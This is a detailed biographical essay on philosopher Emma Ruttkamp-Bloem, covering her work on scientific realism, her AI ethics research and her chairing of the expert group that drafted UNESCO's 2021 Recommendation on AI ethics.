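# Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem: a professional biography

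## Education and work in the philosophy of science

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem is a South African philosopher and a professor at the University of Pretoria. She trained in logic and the philosophy of science and later moved into the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). She chaired the expert group that drafted the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. She has also headed Pretoria's philosophy department and led the AI ethics group at the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR), a South African research network, according to *Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*, a profile from the International Academy for the Philosophy of Science (AIPS). She is a corresponding member of the academy. She published under the name Emma Ruttkamp up to 2011.

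Her early work concerns an old dispute about how much of a successful scientific theory to believe. Scientific realism is the view that successful theories describe the world at least roughly, including parts that nobody can observe, such as electrons. Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for prediction and need not be true. Realists usually argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Critics reply that scientists have dropped successful theories before, so today's may fare no better. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and physicists once explained light as waves in an ether. Both ideas were useful for decades before scientists abandoned them.

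### Model-theoretic realism

Ruttkamp's first answer came from model theory, the branch of logic that studies how mathematical structures, called models, make the sentences of a formal language true. She illustrated it with a toy example in *Philosophy of Science* (2006), the text of an inaugural lecture. The example is a system with one light and one fan, described in a language that has a name for each and a single predicate, "is on". An interpretation specifies a set of objects, called the domain, which object each name refers to, and which objects the predicate applies to. The only axiom is that if the light is on, the fan is on. It is true in three of the four possible states (both on, both off, only the fan on), and each of those three is a model of it. A sentence is therefore true or false only relative to an interpretation, and the same axiom could also describe a pump and a valve.

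She built her doctorate on that openness. The University of South Africa (Unisa) awarded her a D.Litt. et Phil. for *A model-theoretic realist interpretation of science*, a thesis dated November 1998 that she wrote under the mathematician Johannes Heidema and Wietske Kistner. Kluwer published her book of the same title in 2002.

Philosophers then had two main accounts of what a theory is. Ernest Nagel, Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel held the "statement" view, that a theory is a set of sentences in a symbolic language, and that "bridge principles" tie its theoretical words directly to reality. Ruttkamp objected that no such direct tie exists, because scientists arrive at general terms by stripping detail from particular cases, and the terms regain a particular meaning only when someone builds a model for a specific purpose.

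On the "non-statement" view, a theory is a family of mathematical structures, and the language that describes them hardly matters. She objected that an account made only of structures leaves the general terms of science unexplained. In the 2006 lecture she added that the theory is the one specification all its models share, and that without it nothing connects the models, which she called "empty relativism".

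Her own account keeps both the sentences and the structures, and arranges them in a chain:

1. The theory is a set of sentences, together with everything that follows from them.
2. A conceptual model is an interpretation that makes all those sentences true. Scientists choose it to suit the research at hand.
3. An empirical reduct is what remains of the conceptual model when scientists keep only the predicates they can observe or measure in the situation. Those predicates may still cover infinitely many cases.
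4. An empirical model comes from the other end. Scientists build it out of their data, so it is finite.

If the empirical model fits inside the empirical reduct with its structure intact (an "isomorphic embedding"), the theory's terms refer, through at least one model, to the real system that produced the data.

Her worked example is the discovery of Neptune, which she used in *A model-theoretic interpretation of science* (1997), an early statement of the position, and again in the book. The theory consists of Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. Until about 1820 astronomers applied it through a model of the solar system with seven planets. Then calculations within that model began to give wrong positions for Uranus, meaning that the data no longer fitted inside the reduct. Astronomers left the sentences of the theory unchanged and built a new model with an eighth planet,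 whose pull would account for the discrepancy. John Adams calculated its position in 1845, Urbain Le Verrier's calculations soon agreed, and observers found Neptune in September 1846.

Ruttkamp compared the whole process to a clock, an analogy she credits to Heidema, in which data move like the second hand, models like the minute hand and theories like the hour hand. On this view, scientists change a theory only when they have run out of ways to change its models. The analogy fits the case of Neptune well, but it is less useful for telling when scientists have reached that point. Le Verrier later tried the same repair on Mercury, whose orbit also strayed from the Newtonian prediction, and proposed another unseen planet. Nobody found it, and a new theory, Einstein's general relativity, explained the orbit.

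She also meant the scheme as an answer to the argument from history. In the 1997 paper she wrote that a discarded theory may still have models in which it is true, and that space agencies still use an interpretation of Newton's theory to send people to the Moon. Having a model is not enough to answer the argument, because by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, which she cites in the 2006 lecture, every consistent set of sentences of this kind has one. A consistent version of phlogiston theory would therefore have a model too. Her answer thus depends on the last link in the scheme, between model and world.

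That link may not be strong enough for realism. Ruttkamp did assume that science is about something that exists independently of it, though with as little metaphysics as possible, as she put it in *A Model-Theoretic Realism*, a chapter of the book. But by her own account, the fit she requires between data and reduct is close to what Bas van Fraassen calls "empirical adequacy", and van Fraassen, a leading critic of realism, accepts that fit without believing in anything unobservable. The difficulty hardly shows with Neptune, because astronomers later saw the planet, but nobody will see an electron. In 2006 she replied that when the results of completely unrelated experiments also fit a reduct of the theory, some link between its terms and real objects exists, "however 'weak'". Such a fit is a reason to think the theory was not simply tailored to its data, but it does not oblige van Fraassen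 to believe in the electron. In her later work she added a further requirement about causes.

### From Unisa to Johannesburg and Pretoria

Ruttkamp was in Unisa's philosophy department in 1997. By 2006 she had moved to the University of Johannesburg, where she gave her first inaugural lecture on 24 May of that year. The *South African Journal of Philosophy* published it a few months later. (The title page of the manuscript still places her at Unisa, but a footnote gives the university and the date.)

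In part of that lecture, she addressed why scientists prefer one model when several fit, a question the chain leaves open. She borrowed a logic from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham that ranks models by preference and lets a reasoner withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives. In 2005, she and Heidema had used this kind of logic to redefine "reduction", the relation in which one theory accounts for another, so that a reduction could hold under one ranking of models and fail under another. She and two co-authors developed the formal work further in *A Non-classical Logical Foundation for Naturalised Realism* (2015), which draws on logic-based AI.

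The University of Pretoria announced Ruttkamp-Bloem as its new head of philosophy on 20 September 2011 (*New Head of Department*). She had been president of the Philosophical Society of Southern Africa since 2010, and at Johannesburg she had served on a committee on the first-year student experience from its beginning. The notice also lists the philosophy of AI among the subjects she had taught, well before she became known for AI ethics. Pretoria scheduled her second inaugural lecture for 28 May 2013 in the Senate Hall (*Inaugural address*, 2013).

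### Naturalised realism

The Pretoria lecture, *Genaturaliseerde realisme* (Afrikaans for "naturalised realism"), presented the project that had replaced the model-theoretic one. She had published a forerunner in 2011 under the name "interactive realism". Naturalised realism ties belief in a theory to how well the theory adapts to evidence over time. It is "naturalised" because she wants realism to follow the way science works, including the way it corrects itself.

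Her central term is "evolutionary progressiveness", which she defined in *Re-enchanting Realism in Debate with Kyle Stanford* (2013). A theory has it at a given time if it meets two requirements. First, it must satisfy the best experiments, instruments and background theories of that time, and scientists must have significantly altered earlier versions of it to get there. Second, its terms must refer causally, meaning that they pick out unobservable things that cause the effects scientists observe. The earlier account lacked this second requirement. She takes from Darwin only the idea of endless small adaptation to present circumstances, with no final goal, so she rejects the common realist picture of science getting closer to the truth.

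On this account, truth is "assembled" by scientists from many investigations of the same part of the world, including failed ones, and sometimes taken apart again. In *Repositioning Realism* (2015) she contrasted a jigsaw puzzle, whose one solution the player knows beforehand, with Lego, where the same blocks make different structures and the builder works things out along the way. Phlogiston stays in the record because research on it helped lead chemists to oxygen, even though the word refers to nothing.

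Her companion idea, "historied" reference, is that what a scientific term refers to takes shape over the history of its use. She started from the philosopher Stathis Psillos's account, in which "ether" and "electromagnetic field" denote the same thing if they play the same causal role and the later description takes up the core properties of the earlier one. Ruttkamp-Bloem kept the causal role but let the core properties change, provided that scientists had adapted them to new evidence. Physicists repeatedly reworked the ether between James Clerk Maxwell and Hendrik Lorentz, so her change brings the account closer to the historical record. It also loosens the conditions for reference, and she gives no measure of how much a description may change before it describes something else.

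The same trouble affects the sliding scale she proposes in place of the choice between realism and instrumentalism. A theory that fits the data but has no secure causal reference sits near the instrumentalist end, and it moves towards realism as such reference builds up. It can also move back, as happened with Newton's absolute space and time. She says parts of virology have already moved all the way from instrumentalism to realism. The scale is a sensible description of how scientists' confidence varies from case to case, but it is unclear exactly where a given theory belongs on it. In 2013 she used the Earth's inner core as an example of something to which terms refer only tenuously. Two years later, although seismology had not changed much, she found it plausible that the core really exists. She then put quarks at the instrumentalist end "for now", which many physicists would dispute.

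### The reply to Kyle Stanford

Kyle Stanford, an American philosopher of science, gave the historical argument against realism a new form, most fully in the 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly settled on the only theory they could think of that fitted the evidence, and that later scientists then came up with a radically different theory that fitted the same evidence just as well. One example is the succession of mechanical theories from Aristotle to relativity. Stanford concluded that today's scientists are probably in the same position, so their confidence in their best theories about unobservable things is misplaced. Stanford called this the problem of "unconceived alternatives", because scientists cannot weigh rival theories that nobody has imagined.

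Stanford also answered realists who say that the successful *parts* of old theories survive. He argued that they pick out those parts by looking back from current theory, so the parts they select will agree with it whether or not it is true.

Ruttkamp-Bloem conceded that a realist who explains the success of science by the approximate truth of its theories has almost no defence against Stanford's argument. She asked realists to change what they defend, and to judge the whole network of theories about some part of the world over as long a period as possible. She argued that a rival nobody has yet imagined will either grow out of the current theory or come from separate work, perhaps in another field. Either way, it joins the network and adds to what scientists know, and nobody needs to foresee it because scientific knowledge was always provisional.

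She also accepted the point about hindsight, that only later scientists can tell which parts of a theory last. When the scientists of the day guessed wrong, she saw that as the method correcting them. She held that people can trust science because its theories are open to challenge.

She then turned to Stanford's own position, which allows belief in those claims of a theory that a person can understand independently of it. She objected that understanding always happens within some theory, so Stanford must already trust some theories more than others, which puts him on her sliding scale. The objection is fair but mild, since Stanford had already written that realists and instrumentalists differ over which particular theories to believe, not over theories in general.

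A serious difficulty for this kind of reply came out of a conference she helped to organise. The Universities of Pretoria and Johannesburg hosted "New Thinking about Scientific Realism" in Cape Town from 5 to 9 August 2014. Ruttkamp-Bloem chaired the programme committee. According to the notice on PhilEvents, a listing of philosophy conferences, the aim was to re-evaluate the whole debate. A 2017 special issue of the journal *Synthese* developed from papers given at the meeting. She wrote the introduction, and the keynote speaker, Anjan Chakravartty, then at the University of Notre Dame, wrote the closing essay.

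In *Reflections on new thinking about scientific realism*, Chakravartty (2017) argued that a realism which depends on hindsight "is doomed". If people can judge a theory only from the standpoint of its successors, then nobody can yet judge today's theories or claim to know anything from them. He also pointed out that a theory can improve on its predecessor while both remain hopelessly wrong. He does not mention the 2013 paper, but both points are directly relevant to it.

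Naturalised realism gives her a partial answer, because people can apply its test today by believing the claims that scientists have revised successfully or that have stood firm while the evidence changed. But absolute space would have passed that test for some two centuries, and by her own account it was a mistake. Stanford can therefore raise his argument again. At a Pretoria colloquium, *On the Respectability of Retrospection in Realism*, she defended hindsight by arguing that "we cannot be realists about anything except the progress" that science makes in its dealings with the world. Stanford could agree that science makes such progress and still doubt whether its present account of unobservable things is even roughly right. Her reply gives little reason to think it is.

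So her reply works against anyone who expects realists to offer permanent truths, but it does not rescue the realism that Stanford attacked. Nobody else at Cape Town had a finished alternative, though. Chakravartty wants a rule for identifying in advance the parts of a theory that deserve belief, and he admits that the popular rule (believe whatever was needed for the theory's successful predictions) still needs more work. Stanford's argument is also limited because, as Frost-Arnold points out in *Should a historically motivated anti-realist be a Stanfordite?*, it cannot use cases in which scientists had already thought of the successor theory, and those include some of the strongest historical evidence against realism.

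## AI ethics research at the University of Pretoria and CAIR

Ruttkamp-Bloem worked with AI researchers on logic before she became known for AI ethics. Giovanni Casini and Thomas Meyer, her co-authors on the 2015 paper about naturalised realism, both held posts at CAIR. In the paper, the three modelled how scientists revise theories, using logics that AI researchers had developed for storing and updating a computer's knowledge.

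One of these logics deals with exceptions, which ordinary logic handles badly. Ruttkamp-Bloem and colleagues used red blood cells as their example. Suppose a theory holds that all vertebrate red blood cells have a nucleus, that mammalian red blood cells are vertebrate red blood cells, and that mammalian red blood cells have no nucleus. Then any mammalian red blood cell would both have a nucleus and lack one, so the theory implies that there are no such cells. In a "defeasible" logic, the theory can instead hold that vertebrate red blood cells normally have a nucleus and mammalian ones normally don't. Like the logic she had borrowed from Shoham in 2006, this logic uses a ranking, in this case of possible situations by how plausible they are. "An A is normally a B" holds if B is true in all the most plausible situations where A is true. In the most plausible situations with a vertebrate red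 blood cell, the cell has a nucleus. Situations with a mammalian cell rank lower, and in the most plausible of those the cell has no nucleus, so both statements can be true. Someone who learns that a particular cell came from a dog withdraws the conclusion that it has a nucleus.

For changes to the theory itself they used "belief revision", an approach that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It gives eight rules for changing a set of statements when new information arrives. For example, the revised set must include the new information, and if that information doesn't conflict with the old set, the reasoner keeps all the old statements. The rules exclude some changes but can allow more than one, so two scientists can revise the same theory differently and both be rational. This was useful to naturalised realism, which has to explain why not every change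 to a theory counts as progress.

They also borrowed description logics, a family of languages that store general statements (here, the theory) separately from facts about particular objects (the observations). Scientists still have to decide which terms count as observational, and they can change their minds.

The result is a sketch more than a finished model. In 2015 no system combined all three tools. It also leaves out the changes that trouble realists most, which are those that need a new vocabulary, such as the move from Newton to Einstein. Scientists often throw out a surprising measurement before they consider changing the theory, but the rule about including new information does not allow this.

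The paper does not discuss ethics. It shows that Ruttkamp-Bloem was working with CAIR's researchers by 2015, but neither it nor her published biographies explain why she changed subject. She had taught the philosophy of AI by 2011, so the field was not new to her. She also kept up her older work. Her AIPS profile lists non-classical logic among the tools she uses in both AI ethics and the philosophy of science.

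### The ethics group, the symposia and the conference

CAIR dates from 2011. According to SACAIR's *Proceedings of the First Southern African Conference for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2020), it had nine research groups at six South African universities by late 2020, and most of the groups worked on technical subjects such as machine learning and knowledge representation. Ruttkamp-Bloem leads the AI ethics group, which is at Pretoria. Her topics in AI ethics include social robots, the ethics of data, and machine ethics, which is the study of whether and how machines could make moral decisions.

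She founded the "Artificial Intelligence for Society" symposia, which CAIR and the university run together. The eighth, scheduled for 18 February 2026, was about AI companions. She organised it with Filippos Stamatiou of the University of Copenhagen. *The Future of AI Companions*, from Copenhagen's Center for Philosophy of AI, invited papers from law and computer science as well as philosophy. She also founded a colloquium series on the philosophy of science and technology.

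Her largest project of this kind was the Southern African Conference for Artificial Intelligence Research (SACAIR), which grew out of a forum that CAIR held in Cape Town in December 2019. Ruttkamp-Bloem was general chair of the first SACAIR. Because of the pandemic, the organisers moved it from late 2020 to February 2021, hoping that people could still meet in person. In her foreword she explained that the theme, "AI transforming Humanity", was meant to attract papers on the social effects of AI as well as technical ones. Most of the 53 papers that went to reviewers were technical; 25 were about applications of AI, and nine were about ethics and society.

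The organisers accepted six of those nine, including one by Ruttkamp-Bloem. At least three reviewers read each submission without knowing who wrote it. Ruttkamp-Bloem also co-chaired the ethics topic with Anne Gerdes of the University of Southern Denmark, and later became co-chair of the conference's steering committee.

She also headed the philosophy department for most or all of this period. The University of Pretoria announced her as its new head of philosophy in September 2011, and its *Staff at Philosophy* page still listed her as "Professor and Head" in 2025. In June 2026 she signed an email with the same title and as leader of the CAIR ethics group. It is unclear whether she has been head without a break since 2011.

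### Actionable AI ethics

Her paper at the first SACAIR was *The quest for actionable AI ethics* (2020). By then governments, companies and campaign groups had published many sets of principles for AI, most of which agreed on fairness, transparency and accountability. Ruttkamp-Bloem observed that these guidelines seemed to have had no significant effect on what people working in AI did. She warned that unless this changed, trustworthy AI could end up as no more than "a nice ideal". She called an AI ethics "actionable" if it changes what developers, companies and governments do.

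She argues that guidelines fail mainly because they are too abstract and remote from the goals of the people who build the technology. A developer who reads that a system must be "fair" still has to work out what fairness requires for that system and its users, and may have had no part in choosing the word. She was blunter in an April 2024 interview for *Reflections on AI*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich, where she rejected lists of principles that "hang somehow in the air" and that nobody bothers to explain or carry out.

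As a remedy, she argued in 2020 that AI ethics should become a field of concrete research that draws on several disciplines. She also argued that it should work as a "dynamic system", meaning that people keep revising the guidance as the technology changes and as they learn what it does in practice. In the Munich interview, she adds that AI ethics is a kind of reasoning in which people also reflect on where their norms and values come from.

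She based the system on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that asks which traits of character lead people to act well, rather than starting from duties or consequences. Virtue ethics suits a field that changes quickly, because people who write guidelines cannot foresee every case. For example, a company's guidelines might mention only race and sex when an engineer finds that a hiring system works worse for older applicants. The guidelines would not require the engineer to report the problem, but one who is used to taking responsibility would report it anyway. Ruttkamp-Bloem wanted everyone involved with AI to take responsibility for their actions and to hold others accountable for theirs.

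The second half of that aim is important because a bad employer can overrule or fire an engineer of good character. Ruttkamp-Bloem's answer was to spread the work across universities, civil society, government and business, so that a company's staff would not be the only people monitoring it.

She used the term "AI ethics capital" for the knowledge and skill that such a system builds up. These give people who work with AI their ethical habits, and a country can draw on them when it writes its own guidelines. The term usefully treats ethics as something a country has to invest in, like roads or schools, though it is hard to see how anyone would measure this capital.

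### Epistemic justice and AI in Africa

In 2023 Ruttkamp-Bloem published a book chapter that applied these ideas to Africa. She argued that AI ethics there must be dynamic and must uphold epistemic justice, the fair treatment of people as sources of knowledge.

Her case for a dynamic ethics begins with practical conditions. She reported that the share of people with internet access ranged from 4.6% to 85.2% across African countries. The continent's median age was 19.7, and nobody yet knew how growing up with this technology would affect such a young population. A rule that suits a country with reliable electricity, working courts and plenty of engineers may be useless in one without them, and any country's conditions can change within a few years. She concluded that regulation should scale with a country's capacity, which governments should assess through impact assessments and readiness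 tests.

She also argued that African governments need not choose between growing rich from AI and protecting vulnerable people. She reasoned that an economy gets the full benefit of a technology only when people adopt it widely, and that people adopt what they trust, so a government that ignores the groups most at risk also loses some of the economic gain. This argument is probably too simple, because people often use technology they distrust, especially when an employer or a bank gives them no alternative.

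The argument about justice draws on the British philosopher Miranda Fricker, who described two ways of wronging people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. In hermeneutical injustice, a group lacks the concepts it needs to make sense of its own experience, because others have kept it from helping to develop them. Ruttkamp-Bloem saw both in how "global" debates on AI ethics had mostly left Africans out.

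She then connected this to two kinds of harm that the researcher Kate Crawford had identified in AI systems. A system does representational harm when it reinforces a group's low standing, and allocation harm when it denies a group an opportunity or resource. Ruttkamp-Bloem suggested that testimonial injustice and representational harm worsen each other, as do hermeneutical injustice and allocation harm. For example, if developers do not take African experts seriously, they are more likely to build systems that demean Africans, and such systems make it easier to keep ignoring those experts. She said a study of whole social systems "may very well show" this, but it remains a hypothesis. Her practical proposals, which do not depend on it, include more diverse technical teams, easier travel for African researchers, and invitations to speak at international meetings.

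Exclusion also has a commercial side, known as "ethics dumping". The European Commission coined the term, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi applied it to AI. Ruttkamp-Bloem uses it for technology companies' practice of moving core operations to countries with weak rules. She thought African countries were especially exposed because few had a national AI strategy. A later article, *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence* (2024), attributes part of the problem to the guidelines themselves, because vague principles let an organisation signal good intentions while local people, whom nobody consulted, deal with the consequences.

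Western AI guidelines usually start from individual rights. In the chapter's discussion of culture, Ruttkamp-Bloem pointed out that much African political thought gives duties a larger place, because it holds that people become persons through their relationships with others. Her main source is the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, who held a moderate version of this view. He thought that individuals have rights, but that the community has equal moral standing and duties to others matter as much as rights. For him, the common good is what all human beings need, such as peace and dignity, rather than the sum of individual wants.

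She added that she was not playing down human rights in Africa. She was concerned with how people interpret rights and how officials word the rules. In the Munich interview, she gave the example of privacy, which people in a collectivist tradition will understand differently from people in an individualist one, though both can take it seriously. In the chapter, she compared typical Western principles with those of Masakhane, a grassroots organisation that builds language technology for African languages. Masakhane's principles include *Ubuntu*, the idea that a person is a person through other people, and the demand that Africans decide which data represents them. She found a good deal of overlap, for instance between *Ubuntu* and solidarity.

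That overlap makes her proposal easier to accept, but also more modest than the long discussion of rights and duties might suggest. If the values are largely shared, Africa has mostly lacked a say in how they are worded and applied. Ruttkamp-Bloem expects people to follow rules more readily when they recognise their own values in them. That sounds right, though she argued for it from principle and did not test it. She also admitted that it is risky to write about Africa as if it were one place.

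### Can anyone enforce an ethics that keeps changing?

Companies need to know what the rules are, and regulators cannot punish anyone for breaking a rule that is still under discussion. Even fixed principles have this problem. Thilo Hagendorff, a German AI ethicist, called them "essentially weak" because the law cannot enforce them. *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical* (2023) reports his criticism alongside complaints about "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to cover up wrongdoing. Principles that adapt to each culture and each new product might be weaker still, since a company could always claim that its own interpretation was the current one.

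Ruttkamp-Bloem's answer is to give ethics and law different roles. She told the Munich institute that AI ethics is "soft law" and sometimes cannot do what human rights law can. She treats international law as the baseline. The role of ethics is to help people notice harm early and see where legal protection is needed, which it can do because it is closer to daily life than international law is. The 2023 chapter likewise allows communities to interpret values in their own cultural terms, but only within international law.

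This deals with the worry that anything would be permitted. In her ethics, international law limits the acceptable changes without dictating one, roughly as the eight rules of belief revision did in her logic. (The comparison is not hers.) But international law does not solve the problem of enforcement. She wants a dynamic ethics because law is slow, so ethics is most useful in new cases that no law yet covers, where nobody can compel a company to do anything.

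*Ethics as attention to context*, a related proposal, has the same difficulty. It defends an ethics that starts from particular situations, and it answers the objection that such an ethics cannot guide anyone by arguing that guidance can help people find the right action for themselves without prescribing it. This is a good answer for a developer who wants to do the right thing, but it does not address what to do about a company that has no such wish.

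Rules that change can still be enforced. Governments revise building codes every few years, and inspectors can enforce the current version because some authority decides when the code changes and publishes the result. Ruttkamp-Bloem's proposals do not provide for such an authority, so her method is better suited to writing and revising rules than to enforcing them. A government would learn a lot about what its rules should be from impact assessments, readiness tests and the "protocol for cultural engagement" that she called for in 2023, but somebody would still have to turn the findings into obligations.

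### Hype, human-level AI and AI safety

In April 2024, the Munich institute also asked Ruttkamp-Bloem what the biggest misconception about AI was. She answered that many people believed that human-level AI had already arrived or was very close, and that everyone, especially companies and universities, therefore had to adopt AI. She called this "exceptionally dangerous". Her example was the claim that generative AI would transform African education for the good. She said children in rural areas might not have access to it, and those who did might have no teacher to help them spot its mistakes.

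Her view that human-level AI was not close has held up poorly. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their abilities remain uneven, so whether they count as "human-level" depends on the tasks one picks. Her warning about schools has held up much better, because children who cannot get online do not benefit from more capable models.

By 2026 her emphasis had shifted. Her *Call for Papers* (2026) for the ninth AI for Society symposium, scheduled for 7 August, is about the promise of an AI utopia. It lists what technology leaders expect from artificial general intelligence, including abundance, cures for diseases and an end to the need to work. It contrasts these hopes with the views of critics such as Timnit Gebru and Kate Crawford, and concludes that such a utopia could belong only to an elite. It also raises "AI washing", or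 exaggerating what a product's AI can do. Ruttkamp-Bloem organised the symposium with Abigail Backman-Daniels of Stellenbosch University. This is a stronger argument for scepticism than the 2024 claim, because the question of who would benefit from very capable AI has become more pressing as the systems have improved.

She has also addressed the relation between AI ethics and AI safety, the field that tries to stop AI systems from causing serious accidents or escaping human control. In the abstract of an undated talk, *What gives the Ethics of AI its Bad Name?*, she proposed to distinguish the two while keeping them connected, and to show how ethics supports human rights law and helps innovation.

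Her Munich interview suggests where the line between AI ethics and AI safety might fall. In it she divided her subject into a "what", a "how" and a "why". The "what" is the principles and values, and the "how" is the technical work of testing an algorithm for bias or transparency. The "why" is human agency: people should be able to live well and be who they want to be, without being manipulated by machines. Much of AI safety would fit under the "how". On that reading, ethics explains what the tests are for, and she thought it unfair to expect engineers to answer that question alone. Safety researchers might reply that they have their own "why", since a system that escapes human control threatens everybody's agency. The two fields would then have more in common than the frequent disputes between them suggest.

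On 5 November 2026 she gave a keynote lecture, *AI Ethics as Design for Resistance*, at 4TU.Ethics' *International conference on Technology Ethics in Turbulent Times*, held at Wageningen University in the Netherlands. The other keynote speakers were Soraj Hongladarom and Catriona McKinnon. The organisers had asked what the ethics of technology should mean at a time of climate change, authoritarianism and geopolitical tension.

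## Chairing the group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics

In 2020 Ruttkamp-Bloem became chair of the 24 experts who wrote the early drafts of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a set of guidelines for nearly every country in the world. By that year she was arguing that ethical guidelines do little to change what people in AI do. Governments then rewrote parts of the drafts, which they could do without her consent. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021 as the first global standard on AI ethics.

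### What a recommendation asks of states

UNESCO's constitution distinguishes recommendations from conventions. A convention is a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it, and the General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, needs a two-thirds majority to adopt one. A recommendation needs a simple majority, and states do not ratify it. Governments have to submit it to the competent national authorities, such as a parliament, within a year, but they cannot be penalised for doing nothing further.

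In the adopted text, UNESCO (2021) recommends that member states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", passing laws or taking other steps where needed. It also recommends that they engage businesses and bring the text to the attention of universities and public bodies. Companies have no legal obligations under the text, although much of it concerns what they build.

### The experts' drafts

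In November 2019, UNESCO's General Conference asked the Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, to bring a draft of the Recommendation to its next session, in 2021. COMEST, the UNESCO advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology that Ruttkamp-Bloem joined in 2020, had already published a preliminary study. Azoulay appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020, and by late April they were working on a first draft, as UNESCO (2020) announced. They came from all of UNESCO's regions and had a 24-month term.

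As the group's elected chair, Ruttkamp-Bloem headed its bureau, the officers who organise its work. In Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*, she described the bureau's most important task as finding efficient ways to include "the expertise and contribution of every member". She attributed the lack of a global instrument more to the complexity of AI's effects on society and the large differences in countries' readiness for it than to the novelty of the subject.

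The pandemic kept the experts from meeting in person that spring. They discussed a working document dated 10 April, UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), and finished a full text after about six weeks of online work. That text, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), is dated 15 May and has 111 paragraphs, with six values, twelve principles and eleven "policy actions".

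UNESCO then consulted the public from June to August. More than 800 people and organisations answered an online survey, more than 500 people joined regional meetings, and about 500 took part in workshops. UN agencies met in July to discuss the text (United Nations, 2020). According to BONews, 37 UN bodies attended and agreed to send joint comments to the chair of the expert group.

The whole exercise produced more than 50,000 comments, over 2,000 for each expert, so the group probably relied heavily on UNESCO's staff to sort them. The experts held their second meeting online from 31 August to 4 September, according to IFACCA's *UNESCO’s expert group revises the draft text of the Recommendation* (2020). UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) followed three days later, with four values, ten principles and ten policy areas.

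The experts had softened some of their own ideas by then. In May they had proposed certifying AI systems much as regulators certify medical devices, and giving developers a "compliance meter" to measure how well they followed the text. By September they had dropped the comparison with medical devices and replaced the compliance meter with an "assessment guide".

### The governments' negotiations

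The experts controlled the text until September 2020, when UNESCO sent the draft to its member states. By the end of the year, 48 of them and two observers had sent comments. According to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021), the Secretariat, UNESCO's permanent staff, worked these comments into the text in January and February 2021 and sent the result to governments in March. By then the draft had an eleventh policy area, on communication and information.

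Specialists chosen by governments negotiated online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June. Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait chaired these meetings. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), about 300 people took part, representing 102 member states and 49 observers. They covered so little of the text in April that they added three weeks of informal talks. In more than 40 hours of these talks, 130 experts from 70 countries worked through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. The experts could only propose wording there, and the June session approved most of it paragraph by paragraph.

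Ruttkamp-Bloem could explain the experts' draft at these meetings but could not decide what happened to it. UNESCO's rapporteur records her speaking once as chair of the expert group, in a dispute about ethics and law. The September draft stated that ethical principles "can powerfully shape" legal norms and guide people where the law is unclear or does not exist yet. Some states feared that readers would take this as permission to replace human rights law with ethics. She assured them that the experts did not intend this, and that ethical reflection can help people understand the issues.

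The states still insisted on a clear hierarchy with human rights law at the top. In the approved wording, ethical principles "can help develop and implement" policies and legal norms, and the phrase about unclear or missing law is gone. Ethics therefore no longer had an explicit role in filling gaps in the law, which is where Ruttkamp-Bloem's approach makes it most useful. By 2024 she was describing international law as the baseline for AI ethics, which is close to the states' position.

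### What changed between the drafts

The June session ended with UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 25 June. Comparing it with the two earlier texts shows roughly which provisions came from the experts.

| Provision | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No ban | No ban | AI systems "should not be used" for either |
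| Life-and-death decisions | No provision | A human makes the final decision | The same, extended to decisions that are hard to reverse |
| Legal personality for AI | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| International legal framework for AI | States should consider one | States should develop one | Gone from the section on cooperation |
| Sexual orientation as a ground of discrimination | Named | Named, with gender identity | Neither named, but "any other grounds" included |

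Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and using the rating to decide how to treat them. The ban on it is among the best-known parts of the Recommendation, and Inter Press Service highlighted it when reporting the adoption. Neither of the experts' drafts contains the ban. Someone added it after 7 September 2020, when the Secretariat and the states controlled the text, and the rapporteur does not say who in the published account of the negotiations. The published drafts therefore give no reason to credit Ruttkamp-Bloem's group with it. The ban is also weaker than it sounds, because the paragraph defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, and a government can deny that its own system is either.

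Between May and September, the experts introduced the rule that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The June text adds the words "as a rule", which leave room for exceptions, most obviously in war. In 2020 Ruttkamp-Bloem had named lethal autonomous weapons among the threats from AI, and the September draft listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues. The nearest term in the June list is "dual use", which covers any technology with both civilian and military uses.

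Legal personality is the status that lets a company own property or sue and be sued. The experts ruled it out for AI systems from the start, so that people and organisations would stay responsible for what their systems do. The states kept the September wording. Japan asked them not to close the discussion, because countries had reached no consensus and the question might matter later.

The experts made their request for a legal framework firmer over the summer of 2020, but by June 2021 it was no longer in the provisions on international cooperation. Also during the final negotiations, Russia proposed adding the words "on a voluntary basis". Several states thought the words unnecessary, because everyone already understood that a recommendation is not binding, but they agreed to add them.

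Governments also made the text stricter than the experts' draft in several places. The June version says that a state should prohibit the use of an AI system if a public body's assessment finds that it would violate the state's human rights obligations, and that states should not use AI where it would do disproportionate damage to the environment. The September draft had asked for assessments in both areas but did not spell out these consequences.

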